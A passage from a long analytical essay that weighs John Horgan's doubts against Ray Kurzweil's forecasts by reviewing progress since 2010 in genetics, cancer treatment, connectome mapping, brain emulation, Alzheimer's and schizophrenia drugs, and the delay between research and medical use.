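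Collins and colleagues had expected five to ten genes for diabetes, perhaps more. *Genetic drivers of heterogeneity in type 2 diabetes pathophysiology* (Suzuki, Hatzikotoulas and colleagues, 2024), which Collins co-authored, combined data from more than 2.5 million people and found 1,289 separate signals at 611 places in the genome. Horgan was right that geneticists kept discovering more complexity, and in this case they had underestimated it by a factor of at least sixty.

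In 2010 the known variants also accounted for only a small fraction of estimated heritability. Heritability is the share of a trait's variation within a population that comes from genetic differences between people. Researchers had estimated it for decades by comparing close relatives with distant ones. Geneticists called the unexplained part the "missing heritability".

Wade reported a growing belief that the answer was many rare variants, which existing studies could not detect. Two geneticists he quoted, Jon McClellan and Mary-Claire King, suspected that many of the common variants had no true link with disease. Eric Lander, who had helped lead the effort to catalogue common variants, insisted that they mattered.

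Lander has turned out to be mostly right. The supporting evidence came from a statistical method that doesn't require finding individual variants. Researchers measure how much DNA pairs of unrelated people share, and check whether pairs who share slightly more are also slightly more alike. When geneticists used this method on height in 2010, common variants together explained about 45 percent of the variation. In notes on a talk by one of those geneticists, Peter Visscher, the National Human Genome Research Institute (2019) reported that most of the heritability was not missing, but came from effects too small to pass the strict threshold.

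In *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (2026, first published online in November 2025), Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues applied a similar method to the whole genomes of 347,630 people in Britain. Across 34 traits and diseases, the DNA they could measure accounted for an average of about 88 percent of the heritability they estimated from relatives. Common variants contributed 68 percentage points of that and rare variants 20. For type 2 diabetes, the DNA explained about 40 percent of the variation in risk, compared with an estimate of 60 percent from relatives, though the 60 percent figure is very uncertain.

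Part of the remaining gap may never have existed. The Infinitesimal's *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* points out that siblings share homes as well as genes, so comparing relatives can exaggerate heritability. Astral Codex Ten's *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* reports that both sides of the long heritability debate accept the new study but disagree about what it means. The study's participants all had European ancestry, so the percentages may differ for people of other ancestries.

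Measuring how much of a trait is heritable is much easier than explaining how it is inherited. Wainschtein and colleagues write that nobody knows the nature or effect of most of the variants responsible. More than four-fifths of the heritability they measured lies outside the stretches of DNA that code for proteins, where it is often unclear which gene a variant affects. Complexity really has held medicine back here. Researchers have 611 places to investigate for diabetes, which give them plenty of clues but no obvious drug.

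### From a gene to a drug

However, a drug can have a large effect even when common variants in the gene for its target have small ones. Common variants in the gene for the protein that statins block change cholesterol only slightly, but statins lower it a great deal, because a drug can suppress a protein much more strongly than a common variant does.

The best example of a drug from human genetics also concerns cholesterol. In 2003 researchers in Paris and Montreal studied French families with dangerously high cholesterol and traced it to mutations that made the gene PCSK9 overactive. The gene's protein causes the liver to destroy the receptors that clear cholesterol from the blood. Jonathan Cohen and Helen Hobbs, in Dallas, then looked for people whose PCSK9 was underactive. In a study published in 2006, about 2.6 percent of the Black participants had a copy of the gene that did not work.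 Their "bad" cholesterol was 28 percent lower than other people's, and their risk of coronary heart disease was 88 percent lower.

These people were healthy, which suggested that blocking the protein would be safe. In 2015, twelve years after the first discovery, US regulators approved two drugs that block it. In a trial with 27,564 patients, one of the drugs cut bad cholesterol by 59 percent. Over about two years, 9.8 percent of the patients who took it had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 11.3 percent of those on a placebo. It did not reduce deaths from heart disease in that time. The benefit is far smaller than for people with the broken gene, probably because they have had low cholesterol all their lives.

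*Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* calls PCSK9 an outlier, but there is broader evidence that genetics helps drug development. About 10 percent of the drug programmes that enter clinical trials end in approval. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, estimated that a programme is 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetics links the drug's target to the disease. If a programme without such evidence has a 9 percent chance, one with it has about 23 percent. Three-quarters of the supported programmes would still fail, but the improvement is worth a lot because companies spend most of their research money on failures. Minikel and colleagues also found that the size of the genetic effect hardly mattered, which makes the hundreds of weak signals for diabetes look more useful than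 they did in 2010.

This kind of study is retrospective, so a company may have picked a target for other reasons and found the genetic support later. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, tested whether genetic evidence could predict later successes and found that it could for diseases caused by single genes. The Codon's *Does genetic evidence really increase drug success by 2-3×?* (2026) questions how far the figure applies across the whole industry and suggests that it appears more often in pitches to investors than in scientific papers.

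Pollack's example of failure has since become a success. Ivacaftor, one of the cystic fibrosis drugs he mentioned as being in trials, won approval in January 2012, nineteen months after his article. It worked only for the roughly 4 percent of patients with a particular mutation. In 2019 its maker, Vertex, added a three-drug combination suitable for about 90 percent of patients. In its main trial, the combination improved lung function by about 14 percentage points. Another drug on Pollack's list, from PTC Therapeutics, failed. The Human Genome Project deserves only part of the credit for the successes, since scientists found the cystic fibrosis gene before the project began.

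### Rewriting genes

In 2008, Horgan listed gene therapy, which adds or alters genes in a patient's cells, among stagnant fields. Collins and colleagues had also described it as a series of disappointments. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved its first gene therapy for an inherited disease, a rare form of blindness, in 2017. In 2019 it approved another for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease that often kills infants.

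British regulators approved the first treatment to use CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, in November 2023, and the FDA followed in December. It treats sickle-cell disease, in which faulty haemoglobin deforms red blood cells and causes episodes of severe pain. Genome-wide association studies contributed a good deal to the idea behind the treatment. Fetuses make a different form of haemoglobin, and some adults continue to make a little of it. In 2007 and 2008, researchers compared these adults with others and traced the difference to variants in a gene called BCL11A, which switches off the fetal form after birth.

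Doctors take blood-forming cells from the patient, use CRISPR to disable the switch, and return the cells after chemotherapy has cleared space for them. Of 31 patients whom researchers had followed long enough, 29 went at least a year without a severe pain crisis. But the chemotherapy can leave patients infertile, and the treatment costs $2.2 million in the United States, so most of the millions of people with the disease cannot get it.

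In February 2025, doctors in Philadelphia gave a baby, KJ Muldoon, a treatment they had designed for him alone. He had been born without a working enzyme that the liver needs to get rid of ammonia, and about half of babies with this condition die in early infancy. The team identified his mutation and, within about six months, made and tested a gene editor to correct a single letter of DNA in his liver cells. After three doses, he could eat more protein and needed less medicine. He will need monitoring for years, and one child without a comparison group can't show how well the method works in general. In November 2025, two senior FDA officials proposed a way to approve such treatments based on a few patients with different mutations, since no company can run a large trial for a mutation that only one person has.

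### Has cancer seen a breakthrough since 2008?

Horgan wrote in October 2025 that there had been no breakthroughs against cancer since he debated Kurzweil in 2008. Death rates are a better test of this claim than survival rates, because screening can lengthen measured survival by finding a tumour earlier, even if the patient dies no later.

The age-adjusted cancer death rate in the United States fell by almost a fifth between 2008 and 2023, from about 175 to about 142 per 100,000 people. That is a decline of 1.4 percent a year, but the rate had already been falling by 1.5 percent a year between 1999 and 2007, according to figures Kurzweil cited when he graded his own predictions. Fewer people smoke, and doctors find some cancers sooner, so new drugs explain only part of the decline. No single year stands out as a breakthrough in the overall rate, which supports Horgan.

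Before 2011, people whose melanoma had spread to other organs typically died within a year. New drugs that remove restraints on the immune system have since extended survival. In a trial that combined two of them, half of the patients lived for about six years or more, and 43 percent were alive after ten. James Allison and Tasuku Honjo won a Nobel Prize in 2018 for the research behind these drugs. The drugs are a breakthrough by almost any definition, but they came out of immunology, and the genome project contributed little to them.

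Melanoma treatment provides another clear example of a drug that came from genome research. In 2002 a British team searching tumour DNA for mutations found that the BRAF gene was faulty in most of the melanomas it examined. A drug that blocks the faulty protein went on sale in 2011. Tumours shrank quickly in about half of the patients but usually started growing again within months, because some of the cancer cells had become able to grow despite the drug. This is the complexity Horgan described, and it has limited many targeted drugs.

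Such drugs have probably helped lower national death rates from lung cancer. Nadia Howlader and colleagues reported in 2020 that deaths from the most common type fell by 6.3 percent a year among American men between 2013 and 2016, twice as fast as new cases did, so better treatment must have helped. Lorlatinib, a newer drug for patients with the fault that crizotinib targets, kept the disease from progressing for at least five years in 60 percent of those who took it, compared with 8 percent of those on crizotinib.

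These patients are a minority. Alyson Haslam and two colleagues estimated that in 2020 about 14 percent of American patients with advanced cancer were eligible for a drug that targets a genetic feature of their tumour, and that about 7 percent would respond to one. Horgan's statement is wrong about melanoma and some lung cancers, but most people with advanced cancer have not had the kind of breakthrough Clinton promised.

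### Small gains for the money?

Michael Joyner, a physiologist at the Mayo Clinic, and the epidemiologist Nigel Paneth have criticised genetic medicine for years. In the Center for Genetics and Society's *Precision medicine’s rosy predictions haven’t come true*, they conclude that the predictions Collins made in a lecture have failed. They say he expected tight links between DNA and the diseases that kill most people, and expected people who learned of a high genetic risk to change how they lived. In a 2016 review of 18 studies, Gareth Hollands and colleagues found no sign that such news changed people's smoking, diet or exercise, which supports Joyner and Paneth on the second point.

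Joyner, Paneth and John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher known for his work on unreliable findings, argued in 2016 that genomics had become an entrenched "big idea" that kept attracting money without a matching improvement in public health. They said funders should judge it by results such as longer lives.

The history of diabetes treatment strengthens their case. The drugs that have done most for diabetes and obesity in recent years, such as semaglutide, imitate a gut hormone that scientists discovered in the 1980s. Finding the 611 places in the genome contributed almost nothing to the development of these drugs. Cutting smoking has also saved far more people from cancer than any drug that targets a mutation.

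But the critics count genetics as a failure mainly because it fell short of its own publicity. To show that the money was wasted, they would need to estimate what other research would have achieved with it, which nobody can do with much confidence. They also give little weight to savings in the laboratory. Collins wrote that his and other groups had spent about $50 million searching for the cystic fibrosis gene, and that by 2010 a good graduate student could do the same job in a few days. Anyone studying a disease now benefits from these savings, including researchers who wouldn't call their work genomics.

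### Where Horgan's evidence stands now

Wade was right in 2010 that medicine had yet to see most of the promised benefits, and this is still true for common diseases. His remark about square one now looks wrong, because geneticists already had the right method and needed larger samples. Common variants, whose importance some geneticists doubted, account for most of the heritability.

Complexity has delayed and narrowed the medical applications of genetics. Horgan went further than Wade, and overstated the case, when he wrote that it had "thwarted" them. Treatments have come mostly for diseases caused largely by one gene or one mutation, such as cystic fibrosis, sickle-cell disease and certain lung tumours, and they have reached patients a few percent at a time. A prediction in 2010 that the genome would never produce important medicines would have been wrong by 2012.

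Treatments for rare conditions do little to support Kurzweil's forecast, which requires medicine to add about a year of life expectancy every year by the early 2030s, because they barely affect the average. American life expectancy was 76.8 years in 2000, 78.7 in 2010 and 79.0 in 2024. Drug overdoses and the pandemic held it down, and neither is evidence about genetics. But even between 2000 and 2010, life expectancy rose by less than a fifth of a year per year.

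## What has brain research delivered since 2010?

DNA sequencing got cheaper much faster than doctors learned to use it, and brain research has a similar gap. Neuroscientists can now map brain wiring that nobody could map in 2010, but they understand much less about what it does, and the maps have contributed little to the main new treatments.

### Mapping the wiring

A connectome is a map of the neurons in all or part of a brain and the connections between them. To make one, researchers usually cut preserved tissue into extremely thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope, and trace each neuron from slice to slice. They also mark the synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. Software now does most of the tracing, and people correct its mistakes, a job called proofreading.

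| Published | What researchers mapped | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Roundworm, whole nervous system | 302 | About 5,000 between neurons |
| 2024 | Female fruit fly, brain | About 140,000 | More than 50 million |
| 2025 | Mouse, a cubic millimetre of visual cortex | About 120,000 | About 520 million |
| 2026 | Male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | 166,691 | 46 million sending sites, 312 million receiving sites |

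The synapse counts for the two flies aren't directly comparable, because a sending site in a fly usually faces several receiving sites and the two teams counted differently.

Mapping the worm's neurons took 15 years. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the researchers' computer, which had 64 kilobytes of memory, was inadequate, so they traced the neurons by hand with coloured pens. They also had to combine parts of several worms.

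In 1979 Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, gave an example of an impossible request: "the exact wiring diagram for a cubic millimetre of brain tissue", along with the activity of all its neurons. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, came close to providing both. They recorded about 75,000 neurons while a mouse watched videos. They then cut the same piece of brain into almost 28,000 slices, working around the clock for 12 days, and spent six months photographing them. But by January 2025 people had checked only a small part of the map, proofreading just over 1,700 axons (the fibres that carry signals away from neurons) in a volume with about 120,000 neurons.

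The male fly map appeared in the journal Cell in September 2026. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) had released a preliminary version, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system*, in October 2025. The map includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers can follow a signal from the senses to the neurons that move the legs. Proofreading took about 44 person-years, yet only 40 percent of the connections that the software detected have both ends on proofread neurons. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reports that the scientists aim to map two kinds of small fish next.

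Another recent method maps connections between neurons without photographs. Technology Networks' *RNA Barcoding Technique Maps Brain Circuits* describes how researchers in Illinois gave each neuron its own RNA barcode, which special proteins carried to its synapses. The team then isolated the synapses and sequenced the barcodes found together to work out connections among more than 1,000 mouse neurons. This fits Kurzweil's 2008 claim that a field speeds up once it becomes an information science, since the method benefits directly from cheap sequencing. The team hopes to map a whole mouse brain eventually.

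### From a cubic millimetre to a whole brain

A cubic millimetre is about 0.2 percent of a mouse brain, which has a volume of about 440 cubic millimetres. It is about 0.00008 percent of a human brain, which has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres.

If the volume that researchers can map doubled every year from 2025, they could map a whole mouse brain after about nine doublings, in 2034, and a human brain after about twenty, in 2045, the year Kurzweil gives for the Singularity. Progress so far has been slower. The largest complete map of an adult animal's brain grew from 302 neurons in 1986 to about 140,000 in 2024, doubling every 4.3 years on average. At that rate, mapping a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, would take until about 2063, and mapping a human brain until early in the next century. This projection is probably too pessimistic, because nearly all the growth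 came in the last few years.

Cost is a more immediate problem. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing one neuron cost $16,500 for the worm and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. Mammals' neurons are larger and harder to trace, so the real price today would be higher. A government could pay for a mouse brain if it made the project a high priority, but a human brain would be affordable only if prices fell at least a thousandfold.

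### Markram's ten years

In July 2009 Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, told a TED conference in Oxford that it was possible to build a simulated human brain within ten years. He was already simulating a small piece of rat cortex in his Blue Brain Project. In 2013 the European Union made his larger plan, the Human Brain Project, one of its flagship research programmes, with a planned budget of more than a billion euros over ten years.

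According to Larson (2015) in *Big Neuroscience*, the modellers took measurements of neurons from published papers, sometimes by converting printed graphs back into numbers, and adjusted them until the simulated neuron behaved like the real one. Software predicted the connections that nobody had measured, with about 80 percent accuracy. Larson objected that neuroscientists had no theory of how neurons produce thought and behaviour, and that collecting more data would not supply one.

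Many neuroscientists had their own complaints. In July 2014, more than 800 people signed a protest about the project's narrowing goals and its removal of a whole area of research. After a mediator's report supported much of the criticism in 2015, the project replaced its leaders, including Markram, and focused more on tools other scientists could use.

The project ended in September 2023, after costing about €600 million and producing thousands of papers. Its scientists had built a three-dimensional atlas of more than 200 brain areas and a shared computing service called EBRAINS. They had also made models of individual epilepsy patients' brains, which doctors were testing as a guide to surgery. These results are useful, but nobody had simulated a human brain in the way Markram had promised to do by 2019.

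The Blue Brain Project's largest detailed model covers part of a rat's cortex and has 4.2 million neurons, about one for every 20,000 in a human brain. Its builders had no complete wiring map, so they connected simulated neurons that came close to each other and then removed connections until the density looked right. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that many different settings can produce the same overall activity. A model can therefore match a recording without working the way the brain does.

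Other researchers have used large clusters of graphics chips to run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, with very simple model neurons. Markram was nearly right about the computers, but most of what a detailed model needs remains unmeasured.

### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested whether better data would solve the problem. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they applied common neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip used in early Apple, Atari and Commodore computers. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and mapped the connections among its 3,510 transistors accurately enough to simulate it running games. Jonas and Kording therefore had a perfect wiring map and could record every transistor at every moment. They could also check their conclusions, because engineers know exactly how the chip works.

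One of their experiments imitated studies of brain damage. They disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether the simulated chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling any one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others.

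No transistor is responsible for a particular game, so it would be careless to call some of these the "Donkey Kong transistors". Each contributes to a simple operation, such as adding two numbers, which one game may need at that moment and another may not. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the screen, and rhythms that resembled brain waves. These patterns were real, but they did not show how the chip fetches and carries out instructions.

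The comparison has limits, as Jonas and Kording acknowledge. Engineers designed the chip, its transistors are nearly all alike, and it copes badly with damage, so a method that fails on it might still work on a brain. Good neuroscientists also choose experiments to test particular ideas. With the chip, they might change one instruction in a program and see what happens, instead of analysing three whole games. The chip study is better evidence against relying on huge datasets alone than against the possibility of understanding the brain.

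A brain's wiring map, or connectome, is also much less informative than a chip's. Mineault (2026) notes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not how strong each synapse is, how long it delays a signal or how each neuron responds electrically.

Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons with light and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of them. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring map, because neurons also release chemicals that act beyond the synapses. Biologists have had this map for forty years and still can't use it to derive the animal's full range of behaviour.

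### Simulated worms and flies

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which only has to reproduce a brain's output, from an emulation, which has to reproduce that output through the same internal causes. A language model trained on somebody's diary could imitate the writer. But if someone asked about a childhood memory the diary didn't mention, the model would probably invent an answer. Kurzweil's "You 2" would be a simulation in this sense.

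By their standards, nobody has convincingly emulated any brain, even a worm's. They scored published models on ten features, and no model did well on all of them. One of the best worm models, BAAIWorm (2024), simulates 136 of the worm's 302 neurons and a body with 96 muscles. It can zigzag toward an attractive chemical, as real worms do, but it can't do most other things real worms do. Another team trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict brain activity, which they did well for up to about 20 seconds. The results suggest that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

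The best fly model is simple. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated more than 127,000 neurons from the female fly's map. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties, based the strength of each connection on its number of synapses, and adjusted only one number for the whole brain. When they compared the model's 164 predictions with experiments on real flies, mostly about feeding and grooming, 91 percent were correct.

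This is the best evidence so far that wiring alone can reveal a lot about function. But Shiu's team set the adjustable number using the feeding circuit, which made success there somewhat easier. The simulated neurons also stay silent until somebody activates them, whereas a living brain is always active. Shiu wrote the emulation report with four others, and it nevertheless lists these simplifications.

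In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had connected a simulated fly brain to a virtual body and produced several behaviours. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the brain model came from Shiu's paper and that the company had not released the new part, the link between brain and body. Eon also plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Photographing a mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 of the fastest electron microscopes, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, so by 2028 the company would probably have to guess most of the wiring, as Markram did.

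After the male fly map came out, people posted videos of virtual flies playing Doom and the rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault, who examined the code where he could find it, writes that "we have not uploaded flies". The Beat Saber fly had learned one track and could not play others, and it made little use of what it saw. In other demonstrations, a flexible program trained on top of the connectome produced much of the behavior. Getting an intact connectome to turn sensations into suitable movements is still a research problem.

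### Drugs for Alzheimer's disease

In a 2010 post, Horgan cited a run of failed Alzheimer's drugs. Since then, two drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, have slowed the disease in large trials. Both are antibodies that help the immune system remove amyloid, a protein fragment that builds up in patients' brains and that many researchers believe starts the disease. The FDA gave lecanemab full approval in July 2023 and approved donanemab a year later.

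Both trials lasted about 18 months and enrolled people with early Alzheimer's. Doctors rated memory, judgement and daily activities on a scale from 0 to 18, where higher scores are worse.

| | Lecanemab | Donanemab |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,795 | 1,736 |
| Average worsening on placebo | 1.66 points | 2.42 points |
| Average worsening on the drug | 1.21 points | 1.72 points |
| Difference | 0.45 points (27%) | 0.70 points (29%) |
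| Brain swelling or fluid on scans, drug and placebo | 12.6% and 1.7% | 24.0% and 2.1% |

If patients decline at a steady rate, lecanemab delayed their decline by about five months over 18 months. Most of the brain swelling caused no symptoms, but some was serious, and the donanemab researchers attributed three deaths to the treatment.

Doctors disagree about whether patients would notice the benefit. A 2019 study estimated that the smallest meaningful change is about 1 point for people with mild impairment and 1.6 points for people with mild Alzheimer's dementia. Both drugs fall short of these thresholds. Defenders of the drugs reply that such thresholds describe changes in one person, not average differences between groups, and that a small gap might widen over several years. The trials were too short to show whether it does.

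England's health-technology assessor, NICE, estimated that the drugs delay the move from mild to moderate disease by four to six months. In final draft guidance published in June 2025, NICE advised against paying for either drug, because the benefit was too small to justify the cost of the drugs, infusions and scans.

Removing amyloid also turned out not to be enough to stop Alzheimer's. By the end of the trial, donanemab had reduced amyloid below the usual threshold for a positive scan in about three-quarters of patients, but people taking the drug still declined, on average, about 70 percent as fast as those on placebo. Researchers can now slow the disease a little, so Horgan's evidence from 2010 is out of date, but nobody can stop or reverse it.

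### Schizophrenia and other mental illness

Horgan told the 2008 Singularity Summit that science had made little or no headway against schizophrenia. Since the 1950s, drugs for the disease had worked mainly by blocking receptors for dopamine, one of the brain's chemical messengers. In September 2024 the FDA approved xanomeline-trospium, which instead stimulates muscarinic receptors.

In three five-week trials of xanomeline-trospium, researchers rated patients' symptoms on a scale from 30 to 210. In one trial with 252 patients, scores fell by 21.2 points on the drug and 11.6 on placebo, a difference of 9.6. The other two trials found differences of 11.6 and 8.4. The effect was between 0.6 and 0.75 standard deviations, compared with about 0.4 for a typical older drug. This comparison is rough because none of these trials tested the drugs side by side. Xanomeline-trospium often causes nausea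 and constipation, but apparently not the weight gain and stiffness that lead many patients to stop taking older drugs.

Five weeks is short for an illness that usually lasts for life. Many patients would also want to add the new drug to one they already take. In a trial of that combination, reported in April 2025, scores improved by 2 points more than with placebo, which could easily be due to chance.

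The discovery was partly accidental. In the 1990s, the drug company Eli Lilly tested xanomeline against Alzheimer's and noticed that the drug reduced hallucinations and delusions but upset patients' stomachs. Another company, Karuna, later combined it with trospium, an old bladder drug that blocks these side effects and hardly enters the brain. No connectome or brain simulation contributed to the discovery.

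Horgan's claim in October 2025 that there had been no breakthroughs against mental illness since 2008 is too strong about new drugs, though he is right that mental illness remains widespread and hard to treat. Xanomeline-trospium, which had been on sale for about a year when he wrote, was the first schizophrenia drug in about seventy years to work in a fundamentally new way. That is a scientific breakthrough, but the drug's benefit to the average patient is moderate. In 2019 the FDA also approved esketamine, a fast-acting drug for depression that has not responded to other treatments. The US suicide rate still rose from 11.6 per 100,000 people in 2008 to 14.1 in 2023, for reasons that probably go well beyond medicine.

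### Brain implants

Implants have improved more clearly than drugs. In *Can You Live Forever?* (2010), Zimmer reported that doctors had begun testing whether paralysed people could move a computer cursor by thought. By August 2024, Nicholas Card and colleagues could turn the brain signals of a man with motor neurone disease into words with about 97 percent accuracy. The man, whose speech had become almost unintelligible, used the system to talk to his family.

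Kurzweil's forecast that people will merge with machines requires far more than current implants can do. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, and older devices usually pick up fewer than 150 separate neurons. Gawrylewski's *The brain, solved* puts the number of neurons in the human brain at more than 86 billion. Implants can restore an ability by reading a tiny sample of these neurons, but no implant has made a healthy person more intelligent.

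### How close is Kurzweil's date?

Kurzweil predicts that scientists will understand the brain's basic principles around 2030. His forecast doesn't depend on a complete human connectome, because he expects the brain to repeat a limited number of designs.

Some results support him. The fly's visual system contains hundreds of similar columns, and a team led by Janne Lappalainen used wiring from a small region to model 721 of them. They trained the model to detect motion, and its neurons came to respond much like those in real flies. Flies also have a ring of neurons that acts as a compass, with a patch of activity that moves around the ring as the fly turns. In the mouse, the cubic-millimetre project found that neurons with similar responses tend to connect to each other, and that this holds across different layers and visual areas.

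But the male fly has 11,691 types of neuron, with an average of only 14 neurons per type, so much of its brain is not a simple repeated design. Researchers also understand the fly's visual and compass circuits partly because they know what each is for. Nobody can say nearly as precisely what a piece of human prefrontal cortex is for.

Researchers have made even less progress in explaining how brains produce consciousness. In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of wine that researchers would find a clear pattern of brain activity behind consciousness within 25 years. Koch conceded the bet in 2023.

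Unless progress speeds up sharply, researchers in 2030 will probably understand many particular circuits but not how a whole human brain works. AI could help, and has already made tracing neurons much faster, but it can't analyse measurements that nobody has made, and living brains are hard to measure. Nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once, even in a worm. In a mouse, microscopes can distinguish single neurons only in the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres of the brain, because the tissue scatters light. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings from mammals to remain incomplete for the foreseeable future, so researchers will have to learn how to infer activity from wiring in small animals, then test whether the same rules work in larger ones.

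## Was it too early to judge, given how slowly research reaches use?

Aaron Saenz replied to Horgan that 2010 was too soon to look for results, and several new treatments have reached patients since. But a long delay between discovery and use is also a problem for Kurzweil's forecast, because he expects medicine to transform human life within a few years.

### Thirty doublings

Saenz argued from the arithmetic of doubling that early gains are hard to distinguish from noise, so a believer in the Singularity should expect a decade with little to show. A quantity that starts at one and doubles thirty times reaches about a billion, but it is only about a thousand after ten doublings and still below 1 percent of the final amount after 23. Saenz added that research in genetics and neuroscience had not stopped.

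The arithmetic applies only if something is doubling. DNA sequencing clearly met that condition, since by Collins's estimate its cost fell about 14,000-fold between 1999 and 2009, or nearly fourteen halvings in ten years. No similar trend was visible in treatments. Saenz could reply that the trend was still "lost in the noise," but then nobody could tell from the medical record of 2010 that any doubling was under way.

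We also can't tell from continued research whether it was too early to judge. Drug companies kept doing research throughout the sixty years in which the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending fell, and physicists have never stopped working on fusion.

### Amara's law

People often defend slow technologies with Amara's law, which says that people tend to overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. It is named after Roy Amara, who ran a think tank called the Institute for the Future. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* (2026) dates this wording to 1978, though Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, finds it unclear when Amara first said it. The computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider had quoted a similar "modern maxim" in 1965. Digitopoly's *Amara’s Law* (2026) attributes the short-run error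 to enthusiasts forgetting the mundane reasons why a new technology has little immediate effect, and the long-run error to people overlooking how its consequences compound over decades.

Collins applied the saying to the genome in April 2010, two months before Horgan's post, and called it the "First Law of Technology". He used it again that year in *A genome story*, a commentary for Scientific American.

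Amara wrote that people "tend to" make these errors, but Collins changed this to "invariably." If Collins were right, every technology that disappointed people at first would eventually exceed their hopes, but supersonic airliners disappointed people and then went out of service.

The saying is also hard to test, because Amara didn't define the short run or the long run. Licklider's maxim is more specific, contrasting one year with "five or ten years". By that measure, the forecasts of June 2000 had reached the long run by 2010, and they still looked too hopeful.

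### How long is the delay?

Researchers have measured the delay either by following promising discoveries forward or by tracing successful treatments backward.

*Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues, 2003) followed 101 articles published from 1979 to 1983 in six leading basic science journals. Each article clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. By October 2002, about twenty years later, researchers had tested 27 of the 101 technologies in a published randomised trial. Nineteen had at least one favourable trial, five had a licence, and doctors were using only one of them extensively.

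Five years later, members of the same group worked backward from treatments reported as effective in at least one study cited more than 1,000 times. Science-Based Medicine's *the life cycle of translational research* quotes their results. The median time from the first publication or patent to the first such study was 24 years, and the middle half of the treatments took between 14 and 44 years. Treatments that held up in later research had taken about 17 years, compared with 44 for those that later studies contradicted or found weaker, so a very long wait is not evidence that a great treatment is coming. Vitamin E, for example, had been available for decades before researchers claimed that it saved many lives, and those claims failed.

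Seventeen years is also the most commonly quoted delay between research and practice. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers and found three separate sources for the figure, which measured different things. The table shows these three and some other delays from the review.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Original research | Use in practice | 17 |
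| Earliest of four "generations" of papers on the care of newborns | Most recent paper | 13 to 21, most often 17 |
| Discovery of a drug | Sale | 10 to 17 |
| Research that made a drug possible | Sale | 11 to 67, typically 28 |
| Synthesis of a drug | US approval | 11.5 |
| Start of tests in people | US approval | 7.5 |

Only the top row ends with doctors using a treatment. Its figure comes from adding up studies of separate stages, one of which took between 6 and 13 years. Morris and colleagues calculated that, given this range, the total could be as high as 23 years. They also suspect that the figures agree partly because records and memories rarely go back far enough to reveal longer delays. A follow-up study, *How long does biomedical research take?* (2015), adds that the three 17-year estimates cover overlapping parts of the process.

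Averages like this also hide large differences between treatments. Morris and colleagues describe two heart treatments. Experts took six years after a review of the evidence to recommend clot-dissolving drugs as standard, while doctors gave patients the drug lidocaine as a precaution for 25 years with no evidence that it worked.

Working backward from successes also leaves out the failures. Seventeen years may be a fair estimate of how long a useful discovery takes to reach use, but it doesn't show how many discoveries turn out to be useful. The forward study does, and its result counts against Collins's version of Amara's law. Of 101 discoveries whose own authors promised something important, 96 had produced no licensed treatment after two decades.

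### Which of Horgan's examples were too early?

The delays support Saenz on genetics. The Human Genome Project ended in 2003, and genome-wide association studies became practical only a few years later. With a 17-year delay, treatments based on those studies should have begun arriving in the early 2020s. The sickle-cell treatment of 2023 came about 16 years after the genetic discovery behind it, though crizotinib took only four.

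They don't support him on everything, because Horgan also cited drugs that had failed in large trials, and some of those drugs were based on old ideas. The surgeon Judah Folkman proposed in 1971 that doctors could treat cancer by cutting off a tumour's blood supply. According to Science-Based Medicine, it took thirty years to turn this into a treatment. Avastin, a drug based on this idea, failed against prostate cancer in 2010, 39 years after Folkman proposed it. The theory that amyloid causes Alzheimer's disease was almost twenty years old by then, and researchers had already tested several drugs based on it. Those trials were a real test of the theory, and the results were unfavourable, although better antibodies later had a modest effect.

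Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues also found that if nobody had published a human study of a promising technology within 10 to 12 years, researchers were unlikely to test it at all. Defenders can therefore say it is too early to judge a discovery only for a limited time after it is made. In 2010 they could say this about a finding from 2005, but by now that finding should at least have reached human trials.

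### What a slow decade proves

Early exponential growth and slow, scattered progress would both produce few cures in the first decade. By Bayes's rule, seeing few cures in that decade therefore does little to favor one explanation over the other.

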